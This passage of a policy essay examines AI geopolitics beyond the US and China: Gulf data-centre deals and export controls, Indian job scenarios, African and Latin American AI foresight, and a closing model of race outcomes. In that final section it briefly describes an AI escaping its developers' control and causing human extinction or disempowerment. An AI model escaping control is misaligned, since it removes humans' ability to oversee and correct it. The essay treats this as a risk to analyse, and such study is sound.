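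State direction can also produce expensive mistakes. Kalra and colleagues give the Gulf example of Neom, a futuristic Saudi city that has attracted little private investment and whose cost has grown to $1 trillion even though the government has scaled it back. A government can likewise build a data centre quickly but fail to attract customers. Energy is also limited. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi project could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

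The UAE also had ties to China that it could give up. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls its main AI company, G42. AI research was a notable part of G42's work with Chinese companies, but in 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said he was dropping them for American partners. "Frankly speaking, they're not leaders in this domain," he said (Fortune, 2023). Washington wanted this break enough to offer something in return, which gave the UAE more to bargain with than a government that had never worked with Chinese companies.

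### Announced and operating capacity

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). This phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with American partners and that OpenAI will use. In Saudi Arabia, the main developer is Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

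| Project | Announced | Next stage | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | First 200 MW due in December 2026; 1 GW projected for January 2028 | None as of 18 November 2026 |
| Humain's data centres in Saudi Arabia | Over 6 GW | Raising an initial $2.5 billion | Unclear |

The UAE dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which relies on satellite images, company statements and chip supply. Its latest image, from November 2025, shows two partly finished buildings. Epoch AI expected them to open in December 2026 because workers were putting them up faster than a similar building in the emirate of Ajman. That building is more than a year late. The December estimate could easily be wrong by months, especially since the image predates the war.

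The Saudi figures are from *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah. Humain says its plans are on schedule, but it is looking for investors and so has an incentive to say so.

### How big is 5 gigawatts?

In late 2025, the leading company in *AI 2027* has the equivalent of 2.5 million H100 chips and draws 2 gigawatts. At the same ratio of chips to power, a 5-gigawatt campus would hold the equivalent of about 6.25 million H100s, two and a half times as many as the fictional company has and about twice as many as the scenario gives all of China in mid-2026.

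The comparison is rough, partly because chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI projects 253,000 H100-equivalents for Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, almost exactly the scenario's ratio, but 2.02 million for the full gigawatt in 2028. Its figures for a planned OpenAI site in Texas, 4.2 million on 2 gigawatts, give a ratio similar to the 2028 one. At the 2028 ratio, 5 gigawatts would support about 10 million. But by the time the campus is finished, the leading American companies will also have far more than they had in 2025.

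The supply of chips could be a tighter limit than power. The 2025 agreement allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to The Next Web. If each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the UAE would need five years at the maximum rate to reach the equivalent of 6.25 million H100s. The chips would also have many users. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 describes the campus as a place to run AI services for the wider region, while the fictional company mostly uses its cluster to develop better AI.

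None of this computing power was operating in mid-November 2026. Even if the first 200 megawatts open on time, they will provide about a tenth of the computing power of the fictional company's cluster and 4% of the calculated total. For comparison, the 13 large American data centres that Epoch AI tracked when it launched its database held a combined total of about 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

### What Washington wanted for its chips

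Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported in October that the first American approvals had apparently left out G42, which insisted that it could keep advanced chips safe. A month later, American officials cleared it to buy 35,000 Nvidia GB300-class systems under security and compliance rules that G42 had designed and the US government had approved.

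In July 2026 the US Commerce Department went much further by letting the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and a list of American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, buy AI chips for use in the UAE without licences. It also moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries made up mostly of NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, points out that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral export-control agreements, and that Israel and Saudi Arabia aren't in the group.

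The official notice, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives part of the reason. It credits the UAE with "a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the war against Iran that had begun that February, and mentions over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A *Wall Street Journal* headline, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026), presented the chips as a reward for supporting the war. Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected a private motive, saying that Sheikh Tahnoun had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. It is unclear how much each of these mattered.

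American officials require G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their special access. In July 2026 the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. By September it was exploring selling a majority stake or creating a new American company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Considers US Ownership Structure to Secure Advanced AI Chip Access*, but it hadn't settled on either. The deadline also matters for the campus, because lenders will hesitate to finance several gigawatts of data centres if the owner could lose its supply of chips.

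### Gulf money in American AI

The UAE also pays for data centres in the United States. Under the 2025 agreement, it must match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, a promise it repeated in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

Gulf funds have also invested in AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, joined a funding round for OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined one for Anthropic in 2025. *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* (Middle East AI News) reports that G42 bought 1% of the American chip designer Cerebras for $40 million in 2021 and later agreed to buy another 22.9 million shares for $335 million. In November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a new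 OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

These investments make Gulf governments useful to American developers, but probably not indispensable. OpenAI had already raised several times as much in a single round that year, and minority shareholders seldom decide what a company builds. Gulf governments would gain influence if other investors pulled back. A fund that can keep investing through a market crash, when OpenAI or Anthropic might badly need cash, could ask for much more than a share of the profits.

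### What the scenarios made of this

Leopold Aschenbrenner noticed the Gulf's importance in 2024, but only as a danger to the United States. *AI 2027*, published six weeks before the campus announcement, places all of the leading company's late-2025 data centres in the United States and gives the Gulf no part in the plot. A writer in April 2025 couldn't have known the terms of the deal, but the conditions that made it possible were already visible.

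*The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race* (Carchidi and Soliman, 2024), written for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the UAE and Saudi Arabia as entrants in a global AI race. It can include them because it defines AI supremacy broadly, as the greatest ability to manage the whole chain from research to commercial products, military uses and diplomacy. A state with money and useful relationships can be strong in parts of that chain without having the best model.

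Carchidi and Soliman examined a partnership between Microsoft and G42, in which American officials tried to draw the UAE away from China with business deals while using export controls to limit what it received. The July 2026 rule follows the same pattern on a larger scale. But Carchidi and Soliman were also advising Washington, and all five of their recommendations are about keeping the United States ahead.

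The later scenarios from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project mostly repeat the omission. None of them includes a Gulf government that bargains over the terms for hosting or funding computing power, although one had been doing so publicly since May 2025.

### An American outpost or a third pole?

Much of the evidence suggests that the Gulf is becoming an outpost of American AI. The UAE gave up Chinese partners, American companies will use much of the new capacity, and Washington wants G42 itself to become American. If a future US president withdraws Nvidia's chips, the Emirati government can't replace them, since Huawei makes so few chips and accepting Chinese ones would break the agreement.

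People who see the Gulf as an independent third pole can point to who owns the chips. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns those in Stargate UAE, even though OpenAI will use them. Xiao wants the UAE to export AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and a country that sells computing power to its neighbours could have some influence over them. The UAE has also trained open models, such as Falcon. They aren't at the frontier, but the country would still have them if it fell out with Washington.

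For now, the first reading fits better. A third pole must be able to refuse American demands, and the UAE has accepted one after another. In return, it went in 14 months from a preliminary agreement to better access than Israel or Saudi Arabia has. A country in this position has little independence but still makes important decisions, such as which war to support and whom to finance.

The ownership deadline will be a better test of the Emirati government's bargaining power. If Sheikh Tahnoun gives up control of G42, the UAE's most important AI company will answer mainly to American shareholders and courts. If he keeps control and Washington renews the access anyway, the government has more bargaining power than the written terms suggest.

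### The war with Iran

The third reading is that the Gulf is a dangerous place to put expensive computers. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

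In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE and showing its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack. The UAE got its chips through its alliance with the United States, and Iran was firing at the country because of that alliance.

Emirati officials responded by redesigning the campus. They now expect to spread most of it across the country instead of building on a single 26-square-kilometre site. They are considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, chambers inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead with extra protection. G42 says the work is progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

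A campus can still be used for training if it is spread out. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the fictional company links distant data centres with billions of dollars' worth of fibre-optic cable, so that they work almost as one. But cables, duplicate power supplies and blast-resistant concrete would make building in the Gulf more expensive, and low cost was one of the region's attractions.

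There is less evidence about shipping. Smoke rose from Jebel Ali, Dubai's main port, after a strike in March, but it isn't clear that the fighting delayed any chips. Servers are valuable enough to send by air, so disruption at sea would probably do more harm by cutting the oil and gas income that pays for the data centres, or by delaying transformers and other heavy equipment.

Investment seems to have held up. Al Eqtisadiah reported in September that both countries were continuing with their projects, and in November OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agreements include plans to use AI for government permits and for the investments of Mubadala, a state fund. These are mostly promises, though, and a foreign tenant can withdraw. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion even in Texas, where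 Microsoft soon arranged to take the neighbouring site. A data centre within range of Iranian missiles might wait longer for a new tenant.

The war confirmed that the Gulf is vulnerable, but it didn't drive the Americans away. It raised the cost of hosting but also gave the UAE a chance to earn easier access to chips. A longer war, or a direct hit on a data center full of the newest chips, could still change that balance.

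### Futures written in the Gulf

Gulf governments plan a long way ahead. Neom is part of Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030, and the UAE has a national AI strategy that runs to 2031. Like China's official plans, these documents set goals without describing how events might unfold. Larry Ellison of Oracle, a G42 partner, says Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Together with OpenAI's agreement on permits, his statement suggests a future in which the state itself runs on AI, but the statement is a supplier's sales pitch.

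No Gulf writer seems to have published a counterpart to *AI 2027* or *Europe 2031*, in Arabic or English. Political caution may be one reason. A realistic story would have to show rulers making mistakes and missiles hitting Abu Dhabi, and Gulf governments have spent years telling investors that their countries are safe.

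## AI futures written in India, Africa and Latin America

People writing about AI futures in India, Africa and Latin America seldom ask who will reach superintelligence first. Indian planners ask whether the country's software workers will keep their jobs. African researchers ask whose values AI will reflect and who will control the data it is trained on. The best-known Latin American project is a language model with regional knowledge, and its developers did not publish a future scenario with it.

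### Six million jobs or ten million

India is unusually exposed to automation because millions of its people write, test and maintain software, much of it for foreign clients. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, sets out two futures for 2031 in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), produced with the consultancy BCG and the technology industry's trade body, Nasscom. In the first, the number of technology workers falls from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million. In the second, it grows to 10 million. Customer service, which had 2 to 2.5 million workers in 2023, shrinks to 1.8 million in the first and grows to 3.1 million in the second.

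The better of the two futures has 2 to 2.5 million more technology jobs than 2023. The figure of up to 4 million new opportunities, given in a foreword, is the difference between the two futures.

The two totals follow largely from two assumptions. NITI Aayog expects the IT services industry to grow by between 3% and 9% a year, and the price it charges per full-time worker to rise by between 5% and 8%. If *g* is the industry's growth rate and *p* is the growth in price per worker, employment changes each year by a factor of (1 + *g*)/(1 + *p*). A rough calculation can start from 7.75 million workers and run for six years:

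- with slow growth and fast-rising prices, 7.75 × (1.03/1.08)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5.8 million
- with fast growth and slow-rising prices, 7.75 × (1.09/1.05)<sup>6</sup> ≈ 9.7 million

These results are close to the published figures of 6 and 10 million, although NITI Aayog also extrapolates to technology workers in other industries. The number of jobs falls whenever revenue per worker grows faster than revenue.

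NITI Aayog takes a modest view of what AI can do. BCG studied more than 35 client accounts and found that AI raised productivity in software development by 10–20% overall, and by up to 50–60% for simple applications such as a dashboard. By 2026 some companies were promising much more. *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026) reports that the head of Tech Mahindra complained that rivals were irrationally building productivity gains of 70–80% over five to seven years into their bids. If the rivals are right and each worker does 75% more after six years, demand for the work will have to grow by almost 10% a year to keep employment level.

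The largest companies, TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech, grew by only 1% to 3% in the spring quarter of 2026, at or below the bottom of NITI Aayog's range for demand growth. Persistent Systems, a smaller company, said its clients wanted the same work for 25–30% less. But its revenue rose by 16%, partly because AI lets smaller firms compete for contracts that used to require a huge workforce.

India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 people in the six months to September, compared with 3,097 a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). This is only about 1% of their combined workforce, and one analyst denied that it was a sign of revival. Still, about 60–65% of the new staff were recent graduates, which fits poorly with what a former Infosys finance chief told Ishwarbharath B and colleagues, that coding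 agents had ended the need for basic coding. People with five to twelve years' experience in maintenance, manual testing and support seem to be in more trouble, because companies are laying them off faster than they replace them.

The revenue figures resemble the worse future, but the employment figures don't yet. One year of hiring data can't show what will happen by 2031, especially since American visa policies and a shortage of particular skills also affect hiring.

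NITI Aayog's other plans are more optimistic. *AI for Viksit Bharat*, written with McKinsey in 2025, takes its name from the government's aim of making India a developed country by 2047, the centenary of independence. India's economy would reach $6.6 trillion by 2035 at its current growth rate of 5.7% a year, or $8.3 trillion at 8%. Wider use of AI could close 30–35% of that gap, AI in research another 20–30%, and new technology services 15–20%. Even at the top of all three ranges, 15% of the gap would remain.

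This is a target with a plan for reaching it, and it includes no alternative future in which the plan can't be followed. People Matters' *AI to create jobs not cut them* reports that NITI Aayog's chief executive called AI "a job enhancer" at the launch. A month later, he warned in his foreword to the jobs roadmap that India could lose technology jobs by 2031.

In February 2026 NITI Aayog published a third roadmap. IANS's *India's technology services sector can scale to $750–850 billion by 2035* puts the industry's current size at $265 billion, so reaching that range would take growth of 11–12% a year for ten years. NITI Aayog's best case four months earlier was 9%. Nasscom is also hopeful and expects AI to create work in cybersecurity, data and AI governance. But IANS's *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026) puts Indian companies' revenue from AI services at $10–12 billion,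 which is only about 4% of the industry's revenue.

All three roadmaps assume that foreign clients will keep paying for some kind of work from India, and that workers can learn to do it in time. Some clients have already used AI to bring work in-house. If AI keeps improving as fast as it did in 2026, a German manufacturer could use AI agents from an American developer instead of hiring an Indian company. Retraining wouldn't help much then, because India would have lost export income as well as particular jobs.

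### Two options for India

*India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026) takes superintelligence more seriously than NITI Aayog does. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, produced the report, which draws on an online discussion with almost 90 participants and on interviews at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The head of NatStrat, an Indian security research centre, wrote the foreword.

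They offer India two strategic options. It can keep using AI mainly for economic and social development and become what they call the world's "use case capital". Or it can also use AI for scientific discovery, on the model of its cheap and successful space programme, and prepare for extreme dangers. They think India can do both, so the choice is whether to add the second.

Waslekar and colleagues ask whether India will help make the rules for AI or have to accept other people's. They do not give a date or a sequence of events for either outcome. They want India's National Security Council to run scenario exercises on AI-designed biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous escalation, so they see a need for Indian scenarios but leave officials to write them.

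Waslekar and colleagues think India can bargain because it has 900 million customers. When India began requiring licences to import laptops and servers in 2023, Apple, Dell and Lenovo sped up local assembly. They would put similar pressure on AI companies, starting by requiring a report on the national-security effects of every model that enters the country. Like Europe's market power, this works only while a shortage of customers constrains AI companies more than a shortage of chips.

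Money is a more obvious obstacle to the scientific option. Waslekar and colleagues estimate that India could raise about $20 billion from public and private sources over five years, compared with $147 billion in South Korea and about $1 trillion in the United States. More than half of the Indian total is a government fund that must also pay for quantum computing and other technologies. The private-sector figure comes from informal conversations, so the total is rough.

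They wanted India to double its 38,000 publicly supported AI chips by 2028, but the government has since announced a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. Even if all 100,000 were H100s, they would provide only 4% of the computing power that the leading company in *AI 2027* has in late 2025.

### What the New Delhi summit changed

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England and the first in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the research centre Carnegie India, counts how often each summit's declaration mentioned AI safety.

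| Summit | Mentions of AI safety | Countries that endorsed the declaration | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 | China, India, Russia, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 | None among the major powers |

The New Delhi declaration refers to "secure and trusted AI" and mostly emphasizes access and practical use. Singh and colleagues see it as proof that a country in the Global South can set the terms of a large international negotiation. The United States and Britain also signed it, after both refused to sign in Paris. But the text is voluntary and commits its signatories to little, so the long list of signatures is weak evidence that India changed what the great powers intend to do.

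The change of subject also drew attention away from safety. A month before the summit, Waslekar and colleagues had urged India to support international "red lines" against dangerous systems, and the previous November the government's own guidelines had listed loss of control among AI's risks. The declaration did not include the word "safety", though one of the summit's working groups proposed a shared collection of safety tests for developing countries.

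At the summit, thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test their models better in languages and cultures they had neglected. Companies also announced more than $200 billion of investment, though these announcements commit them to very little.

### Sharing the benefits

According to the declaration, AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). The summit produced two schemes for sharing them, a voluntary charter to make basic AI resources affordable and a Global AI Impact Commons where countries can find and copy successful uses of AI (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the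 charter.

A commons could help a health ministry in Malawi learn from an Indian screening programme's mistakes without paying a consultant to identify them again. But neither scheme obliges companies to keep selling access during a shortage, or rich countries to pay for it. Xi Jinping's offer of 5,000 training places has the same limit, because it shares skills but not income or control.

The most ambitious Indian proposal came earlier. Waslekar, in *India’s AI Gambit*, a 2025 essay that shares its main title with the later report, called for an "AI of Humanity Agreement" with three parts:

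- a worldwide limit of 10<sup>28</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>21</sup> for running one
- an internationally governed laboratory for research in science, health and climate, on the model of the nuclear fusion project ITER
- centres in India, Brazil and South Africa to train people from across the Global South

Waslekar points out that the training limit is about 100,000 times what Indian language models used at the time, so it would restrain a few American and Chinese companies and almost nobody else. He compares his proposed agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in reverse, because it would take a privilege away from the leaders instead of granting one, as the treaty did for five states. India would gather middle powers to negotiate the agreement with the United States and China.

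The limit might do less than he hopes. It is about 500 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and would stay fixed for up to ten years, with a review after five. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a training run at the limit after five years would match one that used almost 7,800 times (6<sup>5</sup>) as much compute at the start. After ten years, the factor would be about 60 million. To prevent superintelligence, the limit would have to fall every year, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller projects.

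The limit alone would also not let poorer countries catch up. If a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations costs several hundred thousand dollars, one of 10<sup>28</sup> would cost tens of billions at the same price per operation. Poorer countries would gain little from being allowed a run they couldn't afford. The shared laboratory would help more, since its members could use a powerful system without each building one.

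These proposals also assume different things about how AI will affect poor countries. Training and shared examples are valuable if people there still earn their living by working, with AI as a tool. If AI takes over most of the work they sell abroad, they will need a share of the income from it. None of the schemes from New Delhi deals with this case. *AI 2027*'s hopeful ending provides a share through foreign aid, and *AI 2040* does so through a treaty that gives other countries some of the wealth. In both, the recipients depend on the continued generosity of the countries that pay.

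### Four stories about Africa in 2050

*The future of AI in Africa* (Karuri-Sebina, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) presents four scenarios that look 25 years ahead. Geci Karuri-Sebina led the project, and four young researchers from different parts of Africa shaped it. They reviewed earlier stories about Africa's digital future and scanned for new trends. Then they held online workshops in the second half of 2022 and a meeting in Dakar. Fifteen organisations took part in the later work on a shared vision.

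The scenarios are sketches of whole societies:

- In "Another Green World", villages with their own technology hubs and cooperatives become leaders in innovation. Power has moved from capitals to rural communities, which have long experience of coping with crises.
- "Centre of the Pendulum" is set in 2050, when Africans disagree bitterly about what being African means. One side wants technology to serve communal life, in the tradition of Ubuntu, and the other wants individuals to decide for themselves. Companies exploit the quarrel to sell both sides their products.
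- In "Playing the Power Tune", citizens make public decisions about data and AI through a kind of game, which an alliance of concerned people designed to teach everyone about the issues.
- In "From Africa, With Africa and for Africa", local experts build AI on indigenous knowledge and sell it to the diaspora and the rest of the world.

No superpower decides the outcome in these summaries. They focus on whose view of the world AI will reflect and who will profit from African data. They cite research that AI reflects the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which are unusual by world standards. Better training data might reduce particular biases, but the broader concern is that a whole continent could come to learn, work and govern itself through systems that reflect somebody else's assumptions.

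The project openly set out to describe a desirable future. After writing the scenarios, participants agreed on a vision of "a transformed Africa that is healthy and peaceful through inclusive and responsible AI" and worked backwards to the steps it would require. The School of International Futures' *Envisioning AI futures in Africa* sets out the resulting timeline, which runs from 2024 to 2035. The school is British, and Canadian and Swedish development agencies paid for the programme. African researchers wrote the stories, but the funders had already chosen inclusive and responsible AI as the theme.

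The report has aged badly in one respect, because it describes AI as "narrow", with each system built for a specific task. The online workshops were ending or had just ended when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A village cooperative could plausibly own a narrow system that recognises crop diseases, but it would find it much harder to own a general one that also teaches its members' children, keeps its accounts and negotiates with its buyers. A few foreign companies make the most capable general systems, and homegrown developers would have to compete with them to export anything.

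The question about values has become more urgent for the same reason. Separate tools for farming, schooling and banking each have a limited influence on the people who use them, but if people use one foreign model for everything, its assumptions affect all of these areas at once.

### Rivalry seen from Pretoria

*Africa in the World*, from the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria, uses a computer model called International Futures to project four versions of the world to 2050. It examines whether African governments can turn the competition between outside powers into finance, technology, markets and more freedom to choose.

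| Scenario | What the world is like | Africa's economy in 2050 (3.4 trillion dollars in 2025) | Implied average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable World | Countries cooperate, and Africa integrates and governs itself better | Over $17 trillion | 6.6% |
| Growth World | Markets are open, but inequality and pollution are worse | Large gains | – |
| Divided World | Nationalism and rival blocs hold back trade | About $10.8 trillion | 4.7% |
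| World at War | Conflict spreads and governments become more authoritarian | $9.6 trillion | 4.2% |

African choices matter in this model because integration and better government account for much of the gain in the Sustainable World. In that scenario, the number of people in extreme poverty falls from about 601 million in 2025 to 207 million. But the four worlds differ mainly in how the great powers treat one another. Military spending in Africa reaches 5.5% of GDP in the World at War and 1.2% in the Sustainable World.

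The Institute for Security Studies' 2026 essay *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* concedes that these scenarios underestimated AI and that even the World at War scenario doesn't adequately account for systems outside human control. For a better idea of the speed of change, the essay cites a forecast that is clearly *AI 2027* and calls its findings alarming even if the dates are off by "a year or three".

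The essay mainly argues that Africa should welcome China's progress, because the continent's development depends on a stable world and no set of rules for AI can work unless both superpowers accept it. It puts China only seven months behind the United States, which it treats as near parity. It then cites the history of nuclear weapons, which the United States used when no other country had them. After the Soviet Union caught up, fear of mutual destruction kept the peace and eventually led to treaties and inspections.

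*AI 2027* offers some support for the idea that a government with a comfortable lead has little reason to accept limits. In its race ending, the American president turns down China's offer of a pause.

Parity may help the two countries reach an agreement, but the essay doesn't show that an agreement requires it. The nuclear history is weaker evidence for that claim than it looks. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States had many times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but each side had enough to do the other terrible harm. China might similarly be able to deter an American project by threatening to sabotage it, as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, without matching American models. Near parity can also make a race more dangerous, since a developer that is a few months ahead will be afraid to stop for safety tests. In *AI 2040*, China accepts a deal partly because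 it is behind.

The Institute for Security Studies also calls for an end to open AI systems, because a terrorist group could adapt a downloaded model and nobody could switch it off. (It gives OpenAI as an example of open development, although the company's leading models are closed.) The demand puts the institute at odds with much of the rest of African and Indian foresight. Karuri-Sebina and colleagues recommend open licences and local control of data, and the summit's charter tries to spread AI resources more widely. A ban on open weights would take away African developers' best chance of running a capable model without a foreign company's permission, but the terrorism risk would remain if governments allowed them.

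The essay is an African institute's account of AI, but in it Washington, Beijing and a few companies mostly determine what happens to Africa.

### The trillion-dollar estimate

The African Development Bank is more hopeful. In December 2025 it estimated that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. More than half of that would come from farming, retail and wholesale trade, manufacturing, finance and health. The bank said the gain depends on Africa having enough data, computing power, skills, trust and capital, so governments and investors would have to solve several long-standing problems within a decade to achieve it.

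If the $1 trillion is extra output in the year 2035, and Africa's economy would otherwise grow by 4% a year from $3.4 trillion, the economy would reach about $5 trillion without the gain and $6 trillion with it. Growth would have to average almost 6% a year for ten years to reach $6 trillion. That is not far below the rate in the Institute for Security Studies' best scenario, which also requires peace, deeper integration and better government.

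A farmer without electricity or a phone signal can't use an AI adviser, however good it is, so the bank's conditions affect the result more than the quality of the models does. Faster progress in AI could make the estimate too low if cheap models on cheap phones make up for shortages of doctors and agronomists, or too high if machines abroad take over the factory and office work that African countries hope to attract.

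### Latin America builds a model

Latin America has no widely known scenario of advanced AI in Spanish or Portuguese, at least none with dates and decisions like those in *AI 2027* or *Europe 2031*. The region does have a tradition of foresight, or *prospectiva*. CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, has long trained planners in it, and Peru's national planning centre publishes long-term trends and scenarios. Work in this tradition tends to treat AI as one trend among many, alongside ageing, climate change and migration.

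CEPAL's best-known work on AI is an index it produces with CENIA, Chile's national AI centre. It compares countries in the region in areas such as infrastructure, skills, research and regulation. A minister can use it to see that a neighbour has more data centres or a better law, but not to work out what to do if AI becomes able to perform most office work before the next school-leavers graduate.

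CENIA also coordinates Latam-GPT, an open language model that institutions in many Latin American countries helped create. Its makers want it to represent the region's history, institutions and ways of speaking accurately, which models trained mainly on English text often fail to do. They also want Latin American researchers to learn how to build such systems. They don't aim to overtake the leading American or Chinese models.

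Latam-GPT implies a future in which regional models coexist with much stronger foreign ones. That future depends on the foreign models remaining bad at something Latin Americans care about. Developers promised in New Delhi to test their systems in neglected languages and cultures, which could remove the regional models' advantage. The case for Latam-GPT would then rest on the expertise it creates and the control it gives, both of which would still matter if a foreign supplier raised its prices or cut off access.

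Some people in the region do worry about advanced AI, despite the lack of scenarios. Waslekar and colleagues praise Brazil because its AI bills deal with existential risks as well as everyday ones. They also describe how Brazilian authorities stopped Meta from training AI on citizens' data and backed the order with daily fines. Decisions like these could drive a scenario, but none of the well-known scenarios includes them.

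### Do these authors doubt rapid change?

There are two likely reasons why this work differs so much from *AI 2027*. Writers in these regions may not expect AI to transform the world quickly, or they may expect it but think that their own governments have other decisions to make.

| Work | Looks ahead to | Main question | How capable AI becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap | 2031 | Will technology workers keep their jobs? | Software work becomes 10–20% more productive |
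| Waslekar and colleagues | No fixed date | Will India help to make the rules? | Superintelligence is a serious possibility |
| Karuri-Sebina and colleagues | About 2050 | Whose values will AI carry, and who controls the data? | Narrow at first, perhaps general later |
| Institute for Security Studies, the four scenarios | 2050 | Can Africa benefit from other powers' rivalry? | Less than the institute now expects |

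Doubt is part of the explanation in India. Waslekar and colleagues write that many Indian experts question whether AGI will happen. One researcher told them that "existential risk framing will never be central to India's discourse" because the country's problems are practical. An engineering professor compared AI to nuclear energy, which people have so far survived. In reply, Waslekar and colleagues quote a business leader who said India should prepare even if there is only a 10% chance of AGI by 2030.

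Other Indian experts gave reasons that don't depend on a forecast. Jai Asundi, who heads a research centre on science and technology policy, stressed that access to AI is very unequal between rural and urban Indians. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 could still think that an Indian minister has more power over village internet connections than over a laboratory in San Francisco.

An author's employer also affects the choice of subject. As a planning body, NITI Aayog has to think about jobs whatever it believes about AGI, so its focus on them reveals little about its expectations. Its forecast is better evidence because it assumes a productivity gain of 10–20%, which nobody would assume if they expected machines to do nearly all programming by 2031.

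Doubt about short timelines seems to be a large part of why other authors in these regions write about subjects other than the US–China race. The best evidence is that those who accept short timelines do focus on the two countries. Once the Institute for Security Studies took *AI 2027* seriously, it wrote about parity between the United States and China. Waslekar, who thinks AGI could be a few years away, proposed a treaty that both superpowers would have to sign. Both asked how to restrain the race rather than how to win it, and Waslekar wanted India to start the negotiations.

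Some of these works will soon show whether the events of 2026 changed their authors' minds. NITI Aayog calls its jobs roadmap a living document, and the Institute for Security Studies is already updating its four scenarios. If doubt was the main reason they left out much more capable AI, their next editions should include it. Those editions could still cover Indian programmers and African incomes, but their conclusions would be different.

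## The case that other countries can shape the outcome

Waslekar's treaty would start with middle powers, countries that have enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to matter but can't match the United States or China. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged such countries not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026). *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that a middle power acting alone has little choice but to pick a side and hope it turns out well.

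### Three endings and a wager

The model assumes that governments never set up anything capable of preventing dangerous AI. It mainly covers a future in which AI does most AI research. As in the dominance doctrine, even a small lead then keeps growing until the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can overpower every other state. The superpowers understand this and race with heavy state support.

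The race can end in three ways. One superpower may dominate the world permanently. Its AI may escape control, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Or a rival that realises it is losing may attack the leader's AI programme and start a war between the great powers. War is more likely if progress is easy to predict or the leader hides it badly, because the rival then knows when it has its last chance to attack.

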